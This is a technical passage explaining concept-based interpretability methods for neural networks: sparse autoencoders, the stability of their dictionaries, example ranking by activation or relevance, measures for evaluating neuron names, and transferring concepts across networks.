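ACE and CRAFT usually find a few dozen concepts at most for one class. A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands of concept vectors for all classes at once. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector a into coefficients z, and a decoder, which uses them to rebuild the activation vector:

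z = σ(Wa + b) and â = Dz

W, b and D contain numbers learned in training, and the columns of D are the concept vectors. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the following total over all the activation vectors:

‖a − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with at least as many concept vectors as neurons could use the individual neurons as its concepts and reconstruct every non-negative activation vector perfectly.

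The penalty also makes the remaining coefficients too small. If a single concept vector of length 1 should have a coefficient of 3 and λ is 1, the total is lowest when the coefficient is 2.5. A variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the K largest coefficients. With K = 2, it turns (3, 0.5, 2, 0.1) into (3, 0, 2, 0).

Sparse autoencoders, like other neural networks, train on small batches of data, so they can process very large collections. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained them on activation vectors for patches of ImageNet photographs, using more than 250 million patches for DINOv2. For the same number of non-zero coefficients, the autoencoders reconstructed the activation vectors with less error than variants of NMF did.

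### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn very different sets of concept vectors, known as dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured this difference by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other random choices. They paired the vectors from two runs to maximize total cosine similarity, then averaged the similarity across pairs, so identical dictionaries would score 1.

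These are the results for DINOv2, with 2,000 concept vectors:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | **89.5%** | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | **0.93** |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | **0.93** |

They suggest, as a rough interpretation of the 0.54, that half the concepts remain after a rerun and half are new. The same average could also mean that every vector changed moderately. In one of their examples, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in the other, where the best match had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Retraining the autoencoder would have changed the explanation a user received, even though the network being explained was the same.

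The archetypal autoencoder makes every concept vector a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the matrix example, it could produce (1, 1, 1), which lies halfway between crops 1 and 3, but not (3, 0, 0), which is not a weighted average of the four crops. To keep the calculation manageable, the method averages 32,000 cluster centres instead of all the activation vectors. A relaxed version lets each concept vector move a small distance from its average.

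This raised stability from 0.54 to 0.93 with almost no loss of accuracy, but part of the gain may come from how training starts. In the published outline of the code, the weights start at fixed values, so each concept vector begins at one of the cluster centres. Two runs with the same centres therefore start from the same dictionary, whereas runs of an ordinary autoencoder usually start from different random ones.

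Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, instead blame the encoder, arguing that a single pass through it gives poor coefficients, which distort the concept vectors during training. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder and solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation vector. It also penalises similar concept vectors that are active on the same input.

They compared ConSDL with six kinds of sparse autoencoder on two image encoders and two language models. ConSDL's average stability, measured in much the same way, was 0.84, which was 17.6 per cent above the average of the six but only 1.9 per cent above the best. Its advantage over the best competitor was larger for the coefficients, at 13.3 per cent. They did not include the archetypal autoencoder in the comparison, and ConSDL takes more computation to train.

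Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a stable dictionary could still be wrong. When they tested artificial data with known concept vectors, the more consistent methods tended to recover the true vectors better, with a correlation of 0.90. That is reassuring, but the artificial data were exact sums of a few vectors, and real activations may not be.

### How many concept vectors to use

For the small matrix, the result depends heavily on k, the number of concept vectors. With one vector, the best choice is about (0.81, 0.53, 0.24), which merges stripes and grass. With two, NMF separates them. With three, it could simply return the three neurons, which would reproduce the matrix perfectly but explain nothing. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) points out this problem for NMF in general.

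Minimising reconstruction error can't determine the number of vectors, k, because adding vectors normally lowers the error. A common approach is to plot the error against k and choose the value where the curve flattens. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) used such a curve to choose 1,000 clusters for parts of inputs and 50 for whole inputs. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026), which builds a classifier on CRAFT's factorisation, has a separate step for choosing k.

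More vectors can reveal finer detail. In Choi and colleagues' experiments with the image encoder CLIP, ConSDL produced one vector for golden retrievers with a small dictionary. With a dictionary four times as large, it produced six related vectors for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. Two ordinary autoencoders kept almost the same broad vector at both sizes. Whether the encoder appears to represent "golden retriever" or its parts therefore depends on the method and the size of the dictionary.

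A method can also fail when the data contains too many concept vectors. On the artificial data, a TopK autoencoder recovered the true vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 when there were about 3,000, but only 0.18 when there were about 12,000. The autoencoder had the correct number of vectors in both cases.

### Comparisons on image classifiers

DINOv2 and CLIP are encoders, so results for them may not apply to a classifier. Fel, Lubana and colleagues also ran two tests on classifiers. In the first, they took the final layer's weights for each class, found the concept vector with the highest cosine similarity to them, and averaged the result over all classes:

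| Classifier | TopK, 512 vectors | TopK, 32,000 vectors | Relaxed archetypal, 512 vectors | Relaxed archetypal, 32,000 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | **0.56** |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | **0.62** | **0.62** |
| ViT | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.15 | **0.50** |

The archetypal method came much closer to the class weights with a large dictionary, but for ConvNeXt it was worse than TopK with a small one. How high this score should be is debatable. A vector that exactly matches the weights for "car" represents the whole class, while a useful explanation might need separate vectors for wheels and windows.

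The second test used collages of four objects, such as different gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. The number of concept vectors equalled the number of objects in the set. A method scored well if each object had a vector whose coefficient showed whether the object was present:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| PCA | 82.9% | 80.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 83.3% | 84.2% |
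| TopK sparse autoencoder | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | **96.3%** | **96.2%** |

The older methods did worse than these figures suggest. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 per cent of the time with 9 objects and 80 per cent with 20. The ordinary autoencoder was no better than semi-NMF here, although it had lower reconstruction error in other tests.

However, the ranking depends on the task. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether methods could rediscover labelled categories, such as "person", in the encoder DINOv3. Even a simple sparse autoencoder did better than k-means and PCA, although all three produced about equally good reconstructions. For example, the best k-means cluster for "person" responded to roads.

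Other results are hard to compare because the procedures differ. ACE and CRAFT factorise one class at a time, while sparse autoencoders usually cover all classes. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* therefore does not directly compare its all-class method with earlier class-by-class ones. It also leaves out NMF for EfficientNet because that network's activations can be negative. *FACE* (2025) still uses NMF for class-by-class explanations, together with CRAFT's Sobol indices.

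### Vectors that are hard to name

Even a stable and important vector may have no obvious name. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe each of ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word for a concept or a synonym. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These would be different concepts in a list of reasons for a prediction.

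People were much better at noticing that the segments belonged together. They found the odd one out among six images 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for hand-labelled concepts. So people can see that a group of images belongs together without knowing which shared property the vector represents.

Some concepts seem to be duplicates. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether the clustering had divided one concept into three. They also found a few incoherent concepts, though never among the five most important for a class. One possible reason is that the network can represent images similarly even when they don't look similar to people. In that case, the vector may be accurate even though nobody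 can name the concept.

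## Showing a direction through its highest-scoring examples

People usually learn what a direction stands for by looking at inputs that score high on it, whether the direction is a CAV, a vector found without labels or a single neuron. A program ranks the reference set and shows the first eight or nine images, and the person has to work out what they have in common. Different ranking methods can select quite different images for the same direction.

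### Ranking by activation, cosine or relevance

The most common way to illustrate a direction is to show the images with the highest activation, meaning the largest projection onto it. Another is to rank images by their cosine similarity to the direction, as Kim and colleagues did with concept activation vectors (CAVs). In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) rank images by relevance, the share of a class score that their method assigns to the direction when it divides the score among a layer's neurons.

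The three rules can each pick a different image. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the direction is (1, 0), so an image's score on it is simply the first neuron's activation. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second activation from the first, turns negative results into zero, and adds what is left to the score for a class. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which PCX also uses, divides that amount between the two neurons in proportion to what each added to the sum:

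| Image | Activations | Activation on the direction | Cosine | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 10) | **9** | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | (4, 1) | 4 | 0.97 | **4** |
| C | (2, 0) | 2 | **1.00** | 2 |

Image A has the highest activation, but the second neuron outweighs it. The sum is −1, so the next neuron outputs zero, and the class score would be the same if the first neuron had not responded. For image B, the sum is 3, which the method divides into 4 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. Image C has the highest cosine because only the first neuron responds to it. Cosine ignores length, so ranking by cosine can also select images that barely activate the direction.

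Relevance also depends on the class, so the same direction can have a separate set of examples for each class that uses it. Comparing these sets makes it easier to find what the examples share. For one channel of a VGG-16 network, Achtibat and colleagues show examples for "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", the classes for which the channel was most relevant. The berries, the stripes on the vehicles and the skin on the hens' heads have little in common except that they are red.

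### Adding up a channel or taking its peak

In a convolutional layer, each pattern has its own channel, a grid with one activation per position. To rank images, the program has to reduce this grid to one number, either the sum of the activations or their maximum. The sum favours textures that cover the whole image, while the maximum favours small objects. For example, if a grid has four positions, an image with activations of 3, 3, 3 and 3 has a sum of 12 and a maximum of 3, and an image with 9, 0, 0 and 0 has a sum and a maximum of 9.

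Choosing wrongly between the sum and the maximum of a channel's activations can be badly misleading. For one VGG-16 channel, Achtibat and colleagues found that the images with the highest summed activation had a maritime theme, while those with the highest single activation mostly showed the legs of long-haired dogs. For another channel, the images with the highest single activation showed bow ties and neckties, while those with the highest sum showed round or orange things. When they ranked images by relevance instead, they got maritime images for the first channel and ties for the second, whether they used the sum or the maximum. Across the whole network, ranking by relevance was also less sensitive to this choice than ranking by activation.

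### When the strongest response isn't the most useful one

A third VGG-16 channel responded most strongly to brightly coloured vehicles and to fruit and vegetables with a coarse texture. Of the ten classes with the highest average activation, eight were vehicles and the other two were bananas and artichokes. But the channel was most relevant for the classes "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", and the example images were mostly grey. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network mainly uses the channel to detect the texture of reptile scales.

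The figures for individual images support this. For the alligator photograph at the top of the relevance ranking, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1 per cent of the total relevance (ignoring signs). For the ambulance at the top of the activation ranking, it ranked 27th, with 0.8 per cent.

In a related network, the images that activated one channel most showed thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers. The images for which the channel had the highest relevance mostly showed writing. Achtibat and colleagues traced this to watermarks on photographs in several ImageNet classes, including "safe", "whistle" and "can opener". For a photograph of a safe, they switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and concluded that these channels contributed to the prediction but did not determine it. The channel that responded to white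 lines also had legitimate uses, such as recognising a puma's whiskers, so deleting it could harm the recognition of other classes.

The two rules also disagreed beyond these selected cases. Across the convolutional layers of VGG-16, the top images by activation and the top images by relevance had less than 30 per cent in common on average. Part of the difference in early layers is harmless, because almost every photograph contains an edge or a patch of red, so the two rules can pick different images of the same feature.

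Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both sets. The examples with high relevance show how the network uses a channel for its predictions, but they can leave out other things that activate it. Someone who saw only the examples of writing would not know that the channel also responds to spider webs.

### Concept relevance propagation

Even a well-chosen example may contain many things besides the one that matters. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) produces a heat map for one channel at a time. It works backwards from the class score, like ordinary relevance propagation, but at the chosen layer it sets the relevance of all other channels to zero. If the channels for fur, eyes and snout have relevances of 5, 3 and 2 for "dog", an ordinary heat map distributes all 10 points over the pixels, while a heat map for the fur channel distributes only its 5.

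The program can apply the same idea to the examples. It crops each one to the part of the image that could have affected the channel's strongest response, then blacks out the pixels where the heat map falls below, say, 40 per cent of its maximum. In one set of examples, the most striking features were a red dot on a bird's head and the blue sparks from a drill. Cropping and masking showed that the channel responded to the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like lines of the sparks. Achtibat and colleagues say in a footnote that the full images had misled them.

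They also tested CRP on people without a background in AI. Participants saw explanations of predictions from two networks, one of which had learned to use a black border around the image, and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. With CRP heat maps and examples, people recognised the influence 89 per cent of the time and correctly ruled it out 73 per cent of the time. With the best of four ordinary kinds of heat map, the figures were 75 and 53 per cent. Only 25 people tested each method, and participants rated the CRP explanations the least clear. The study compared CRP only with heat maps, so it does not establish that people learn more from examples with high relevance than from those with high activation.

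### What the top nine images leave out

The highest-scoring images are a small and unusual part of the images that activate a direction. Suppose 50 images score above 5, and all of them are striped. Another 2,000 score between 1 and 5, and 30 per cent of these are striped. All other images score below 1, and we can count them as not activating the direction.

Of the 2,050 images that activate the direction, 50 + 600 = 650, or 32 per cent, are striped. The other 1,400 activate it for some other reason. A person who looks at the top nine sees only striped images and concludes that the direction stands for stripes, and looking at the top 50 would strengthen that conclusion.

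The weaker responses can also add up to a larger total than the strongest ones. If the top 50 images have an average score of 6 and another 2,000 have an average of 2, the top images contribute 300 points and the others 4,000. Most of the input that a layer receives from this direction then comes from images that no one has looked at.

One remedy is to take examples from the whole range of activations. The chance that nine images picked at random from the 2,050 would all be striped is about 1 in 30,000. But a random sample that small would probably include none of the 50 strongest, so it is better to divide the range into bands and show a few images from each. The display should also state how many images each band contains. Otherwise, a person who sees five images from the top band and five from the lower one would expect about 65 per cent of all the active images to be striped, which is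 twice the true figure.

Images that don't activate the direction are useful too. If many of them are striped, stripes alone can't explain the strong responses, and the top 50 images must share something else.

### The same direction in another dataset

The top images also depend on the reference set, because they can only come from that set. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues reported that the same direction in a language model can appear to mean different things in different datasets. Someone who used only one of these datasets might find a clear pattern and have no reason to doubt it.

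A narrow reference set also makes the examples hard to interpret. Achtibat and colleagues examined a network that classifies birds and found that the top examples for a channel often showed whole birds of the same species. Such birds share their colours, markings and shape, so any of these could explain the channel's response. Adding ImageNet photographs to the reference set made the examples more varied, and the researchers could then link one channel to a texture of small dots and another to a red spot.

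The network may respond oddly to images from outside its training data, but adding them is still a useful check on a proposed meaning. If a direction seems to stand for "red spot" among birds, it should also score high on red spots that are not on birds.

Anyone who can alter the network can also change a direction's top examples without much loss of accuracy.

### Predicting a neuron's response from examples

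If examples show what a channel responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

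The researchers tested whether synthetic images are better examples than photographs. A program makes a synthetic image by starting with noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the channel's activation, which in theory gives a purer picture of what the channel responds to. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs, 82 per cent with synthetic images, and close to the chance level of 50 per cent without any examples. They were also faster and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images.

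A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of examples. These were two of the conditions:

| Examples shown | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One with high activation | **73%** | 64% |
| Nine with high and nine with low activation | **91%** | 72% |

A single top example is therefore a poor basis for understanding a channel, although papers often show only one. Experts on neural networks did no better than other people. Results also did not differ significantly between randomly picked channels and ones that earlier work had singled out as easy to interpret.

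Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by taking both new photographs from the extremes of the channel's range, so the figures are close to an upper limit. In the stripes example, someone who had seen only striped images could easily choose between a photograph that scores 6 and one that scores 0. If the photographs scored 4 and 2, knowing about the stripes would help much less.

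Later work confirmed both the main result and this limitation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the experiment online with nine networks, 767 units (mostly channels) and more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

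People shown photographs as examples were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old by then, and some seemed slightly harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but it was unrelated to how well people did with photographs. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network tested with both. People did far worse when the researchers used new photographs with less extreme activations.

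Zimmermann and colleagues expected that larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more neurons and so less need to use one neuron for several features. Their results are evidence against this for single units in networks of the size they tested. They did not test CAVs or the vectors found by sparse autoencoders.

### From images to names

As with ACE's concepts, people can do well on such a task even when they cannot name what the images share. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had chosen the right photograph, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

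In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked five people to name what a bird classifier responds to. For each of 12 species, they trained a small added network that reproduced the classifier's score for that species from five features instead of 4,096. For every test image of the species, they made heat maps of the features that together supplied at least 90 per cent of the positive part of the score. The participants sorted these heat maps into groups and named each group. They therefore saw each feature in every test image where it mattered, including images where its response was moderate.

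For most species, participants left between 20 and 40 per cent of the heat maps unnamed, and they largely agreed on which ones. Some of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the image or an unclear part of the background. Others made sense but had too few similar maps to form a group.

One feature often covered several concepts. For the Laysan albatross, on average only 41 per cent of a feature's named heat maps belonged to its most common concept, so labelling each feature with its most common name would have mislabelled the rest. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues instead named each response. For the black-capped vireo, in one person's naming, "eye" was the complete explanation for 88 per cent of the images. This might raise doubts about the classifier's robustness, because it would have little else to use if the eye were hidden.

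A program can also propose the names. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets. The researchers linked the photographs' existing object labels to a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. For each neuron, they divided 1,370 photographs into those that activated it and those that did not. In a step they call concept induction, a reasoning program then searched for descriptions, such as "contains a table and a bed", that fitted the first group and not the second.

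The two groups depend on a threshold, so they tried three versions:

- Images with at least half the neuron's highest activation, against all others.
- Images with at least half the highest activation, against those with exactly zero.
- Images with any activation above zero, against those with exactly zero.

For one neuron, the 50 best descriptions used only 15 different words, including "ceiling", "chair", "floor", "lamp", "table" and "window". These words suggest a furnished room, but it is hard to tell which of the objects the neuron responds to because they nearly always appear together in the photographs.

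New images can help to separate candidate labels for a neuron. Dalal and colleagues searched Google for each word, kept at least 140 images per word, and ran these through the network to see whether they activated the neuron. Some did. Search results can also include unrelated images, such as a watch called Edifice for the word "edifice". The researchers conclude that the procedure can attach meaningful labels to neurons. But searching for tables tests only whether tables activate the neuron, not what else does.

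### Names that are too generic or too specific

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines how researchers decide whether a name fits a neuron. The paper illustrates the difficulty with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds only to pets. The name "animal" is too generic because it includes images that do not activate the neuron, while "dog" is too specific because it leaves out the cat.

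They compared 18 measures of fit, including the following:

- Recall: the share of active images that show the named concept.
- Precision: the share of images of the concept that activate the neuron.
- Intersection over union (IoU): the number of images that are active and show the concept, divided by the number that are active, show the concept, or both.

| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
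| Dog | 0.67 | **1** | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | **1** | 0.33 |
| Pet | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| Animal | **1** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU singles out the right name. Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell it from "dog" or "cat".

Perhaps the most common test is to ask people whether a name fits the top images, but this measures only recall. In the stripes example, suppose the reference set contains 1,000 striped images. If only scores above 5 count as active, the name "striped" has a recall of 100 per cent, but its precision and IoU are both 5 per cent, because only 50 of the 1,000 striped images are active. If scores above 1 count as active, recall falls to 32 per cent, precision rises to 65 per cent and the IoU is 27 per cent. The name is a poor description at both thresholds, even though it would get a perfect score in a test on the top images.

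Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity checks for any such measure. They start with a name that fits a neuron well and a list of the images it applies to. The missing labels test removes a random half of the images from the list, which makes the name too specific. The extra labels test adds random images until the list is twice as long, which makes it too generic. Both changes should lower the score. They ran the tests on image and language models and counted the share of neurons for which the score fell:

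| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | **99.4%** | **99.9%** |
| Correlation, top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine, IoU and two others designed for rare events. The others failed mainly because many neurons are active for very few inputs. Accuracy, for example, counts an image as a success if it neither activates the neuron nor shows the concept. If a neuron is active for 1 image in 1,000, a name that applies to none of the images is 99.9 per cent accurate.

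Dalal and colleagues rank descriptions by a form of accuracy. The problem is less severe for them because they chose neurons that were active for more than half of the photographs, but it could be serious for the sparse vectors that autoencoders produce.

The last row of the table covers a popular way to avoid labelling thousands of inputs, which is to take half of the sample from the highest activations and half at random. This gives the top inputs far more influence than they have in the whole dataset, so the score behaves more like recall and often fails to detect names that are too generic.

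The experiments in which people chose between two photographs have a similar weakness. A person who thinks a dog neuron responds to all animals will still choose correctly if the other photograph shows a car. Oikarinen and colleagues class Zimmermann and colleagues' version as close to a measure called AUC, which passed the missing labels test but detected the extra labels for only 59 per cent of neurons.

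In a further test, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions, such as final-layer neurons, which each stand for a class. They checked whether each measure scored the right names higher than the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for correlation computed on top-scoring and random images.

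## What access to the model is needed, and whether explanations carry over

Checking a neuron's name against images requires the neuron's activations, which many people who want an explanation can't get. A hospital that rents a classifier over the internet may receive only a label and a probability for each scan. The examples the hospital can show a doctor depend on what the supplier returns and which images the hospital has.

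### Six levels of access

Each row of this table includes the access in the rows above it. The last column lists what a person loses by having only the access in the row above.

| Access to the model | Methods it allows | Loss one level down |
|---|---|---|
| None, only reference data | Neighbours by raw pixels; k-medoids or MMD-critic on raw inputs | The examples themselves |
| Predicted labels or scores | Prototypes chosen from the images that the network assigns to a class; local surrogates | Any connection between the examples and this classifier |
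| An embedding, usually the last hidden layer's activation vector | Neighbours by Euclidean distance or cosine; CAVs, clusters and sparse autoencoders for that layer; COLE, given the class weights | Which images the network represents similarly |
| Activations of any layer | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors; a choice of layer, as in EBE-DNN; top-activating examples for any neuron | Features that later layers merge or discard |
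| Gradients | TCAV scores at earlier layers; gradient cosine; influence functions; with the weights, PCX and CRP | How a small change in an activation or a weight affects the score |
| Training checkpoints | Records of how each training image changed the network | How the network arrived at its final weights |

A user can sometimes reconstruct part of a higher level of access from a lower one. Each class score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant. If a supplier returns both the embedding and the scores for the Toronto network, 4,097 images are normally enough to solve for a class's 4,096 weights and its constant. The user can then compute contributions. If the supplier returns probabilities instead, the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities gives only the difference between their scores. In the toy network, the scores were 3.5 and 2, and ln(0.82/0.18)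 is about 1.5. The user can therefore find the difference between the two classes' weights, which is enough to tell which features favour "cat" over "dog".

Gradients are harder to rebuild. A user can approximate the gradient with respect to the pixels by changing one colour value at a time, but this takes 150,529 queries for a photograph with 150,528 values. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe attacks on closed models that estimate gradients from many queries, and point out that open access would give more precise gradients at once. Queries alone do not give the gradient that gradient cosine uses, which is taken with respect to the hidden weights.

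Read access to activations is not enough to compute CRAFT's Sobol indices, which requires running the later layers on altered activations. Anyone who can do that can also estimate a directional derivative without gradients, by adding a small multiple of the CAV to the activations and measuring how the score changes.

*Responsibility* (2022) describes a method that examines the training process to find the images that caused the largest positive changes in the output neurons. The method needs access to that process because the finished network doesn't contain a record of these changes.

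All of these methods also need images to show, and access to the model doesn't guarantee access to its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing, notes that "white-box" access, which covers the weights, source code and training procedure, typically excludes the training data. Someone who has all the weights may therefore still have no training images to rank.

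### How many neighbours two networks share

An explanation computed from a network's internals holds for one layer and one set of weights. If the supplier retrains the network or replaces it with one of a different design, the same query may get different neighbours.

The usual way to measure this is neighbourhood overlap, the share of an image's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, averaged over many images. If four of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, its overlap is 0.4. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) uses the same measure to compare two layers of one network.

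Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, compared the 10 nearest neighbours that different families of networks return before and after training. Pairs of families that shared more neighbours while their weights were still random also tended to share more after training. The correlation was 0.69 across 21 pairs of image-network families and 0.91 across 42 pairs of text-network families. So when two trained classifiers return the same neighbours, some of the agreement may come from their designs rather than from what they learned.

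The overlap between two models' nearest neighbours also depends on the size of the reference set, so it means little without the number of images searched. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared an image encoder with a language model on pairs of images and captions. The overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to search to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small set, two models can pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image encoder might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models for the same kind of data didn't show this decline, so it may not apply to two image classifiers.

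Two models can have the same neighbours for an example but differ in how close those neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a test of 204 pairs of models in which shared neighbours count for less when their similarity scores differ between the two models. As the test became stricter, agreement approached zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for image and language models, which match on which points are close but not on how close they are. The distance at which a neighbour is too far away to be relevant therefore has to be set separately for each network.

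*Responsibility* retrained the same network on MNIST, for three runs in total, changing only the random seed. The method selected some of the same images in all three runs, but each run also had images that the others did not. Because this covers only one small network and a few dozen images per run, it shows that retraining can change the explanations, but not how often it does. A supplier can measure this directly by training a second copy of its classifier with another seed and computing how much the two copies' explanations overlap on its own reference set.

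### Why a CAV can't be copied into another network

A CAV can stop working when the network changes, even if every query keeps the same neighbours. Suppose a network with two neurons gives a striped image the activation vector (3, 1) and a plain one (1, 1), so the CAV for "striped" is (1, 0). A second network is identical except that its neurons are in the opposite order, so it gives the images the vectors (1, 3) and (1, 1). The distances between images are unchanged, so every query has the same neighbours. But both images now score 1 on the CAV copied from the first network, so it no longer distinguishes striped images from plain ones. The correct CAV for the second network is (0, 1).

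Real networks differ by more than the order of their neurons. If one has 512 neurons at the chosen layer and another has 2,048, the copied vector has the wrong number of entries. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) tried to match sets of neurons between networks with the same design but different random seeds. For deep networks, the similarity at the same layer was almost zero.

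*Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) compared pairs of CIFAR networks that started from different random weights, and found that the cosine between two networks' representations did not rise with the share of neighbours they had in common. We would expect this if the networks arrange images similarly but along different axes.

The simplest solution is to recompute the CAV by running the same concept images through the new network. This requires the new network's activations and the original labelled images. The next two methods are for people who lack labelled images or want to compare concepts across networks.

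### Mapping one activation space onto another

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, learn to predict one network's activation vectors from another's. They run the same images through both and choose a matrix W and a vector b that minimise

(1/n) Σ ‖Wᵀf(xᵢ) + b − g(xᵢ)‖²

where f(xᵢ) is the source network's activation vector for image i and g(xᵢ) is the target network's. The map can rotate, stretch and shift the space but can't bend it, which limits how much new structure it can add.

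A CAV v from the target network can then score images from the source network:

v · (Wᵀf + b) = (Wv) · f + v · b

The last term is the same for every image, so the vector's counterpart in the source network is Wv. In the example with the swapped neurons, W turns (1, 0) into (0, 1).

For many pairs of networks, the map predicted more than 60 per cent of the variance in the target's activations. Moayeri and colleagues also fed the mapped vectors into the target's final layer and divided the resulting accuracy by the target's own. If the target is right for 80 per cent of images and the mapped vectors give 72 per cent, the retained accuracy is 0.9. Retained accuracy was high for most pairs, and about a fifth of ImageNet's training images was enough to learn the map. Maps from CLIP to other networks worked badly. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's relatively short vectors, which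 give the map fewer numbers to predict from.

All the networks except CLIP had been trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the images for learning and testing the maps. Networks with less in common might be harder to connect. Retained accuracy measures only whether a map preserves information about the classes. In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues trained the map to predict the ImageNet classes correctly instead of reproducing the target's activations. It did about 5 per cent better on tasks related to ImageNet but 11 per cent worse on unrelated ones, such as recognising textures and colours. A map can therefore classify well but lose the concept someone wants to transfer.

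CLIP is a useful target because it places images and text in the same space, so a phrase such as "red food" gives a concept vector without any labelled images. Moayeri and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 and 28 labelled attributes. On average, an image with an attribute had a 0.8 probability of scoring higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. But in a separate test, most of the mapped networks recognised digits only slightly better than chance.

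A vector made this way depends on how CLIP represents the phrase. If CLIP associates "doctor" with white coats, the mapped vector may rank images of white coats highly even if the classifier responds to stethoscopes. Even a good ranking would show only that the concept can be decoded from the classifier's activations.

### One dictionary for several networks

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) give each network its own encoder and concept vectors but make the networks share the coefficients. If coefficient 12 stands for "dog face", it should be high for a dog's face whichever network supplied the activations. In each training step, the program picks one network at random, turns its activations into coefficients, and uses these to reconstruct the activations of all the networks. The loss is the sum of all the reconstruction errors, so the coefficients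 have to capture what the networks have in common.

One autoencoder learned 6,144 concepts from the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (an encoder trained on images and text) and a ViT classifier trained on ImageNet. Concept coefficients from one network could partly reconstruct the activations of the other two. More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in all three networks.

A concept can be active equally often in different networks but for different images. For roughly the 100 concepts most important for reconstruction, all three networks responded together in 50 to 80 per cent of cases. The overall figures were lower, at 27 per cent for DINOv2, 33 per cent for the classifier and 34 per cent for SigLIP. Images chosen from one network to illustrate a shared concept may therefore not activate that concept in another.

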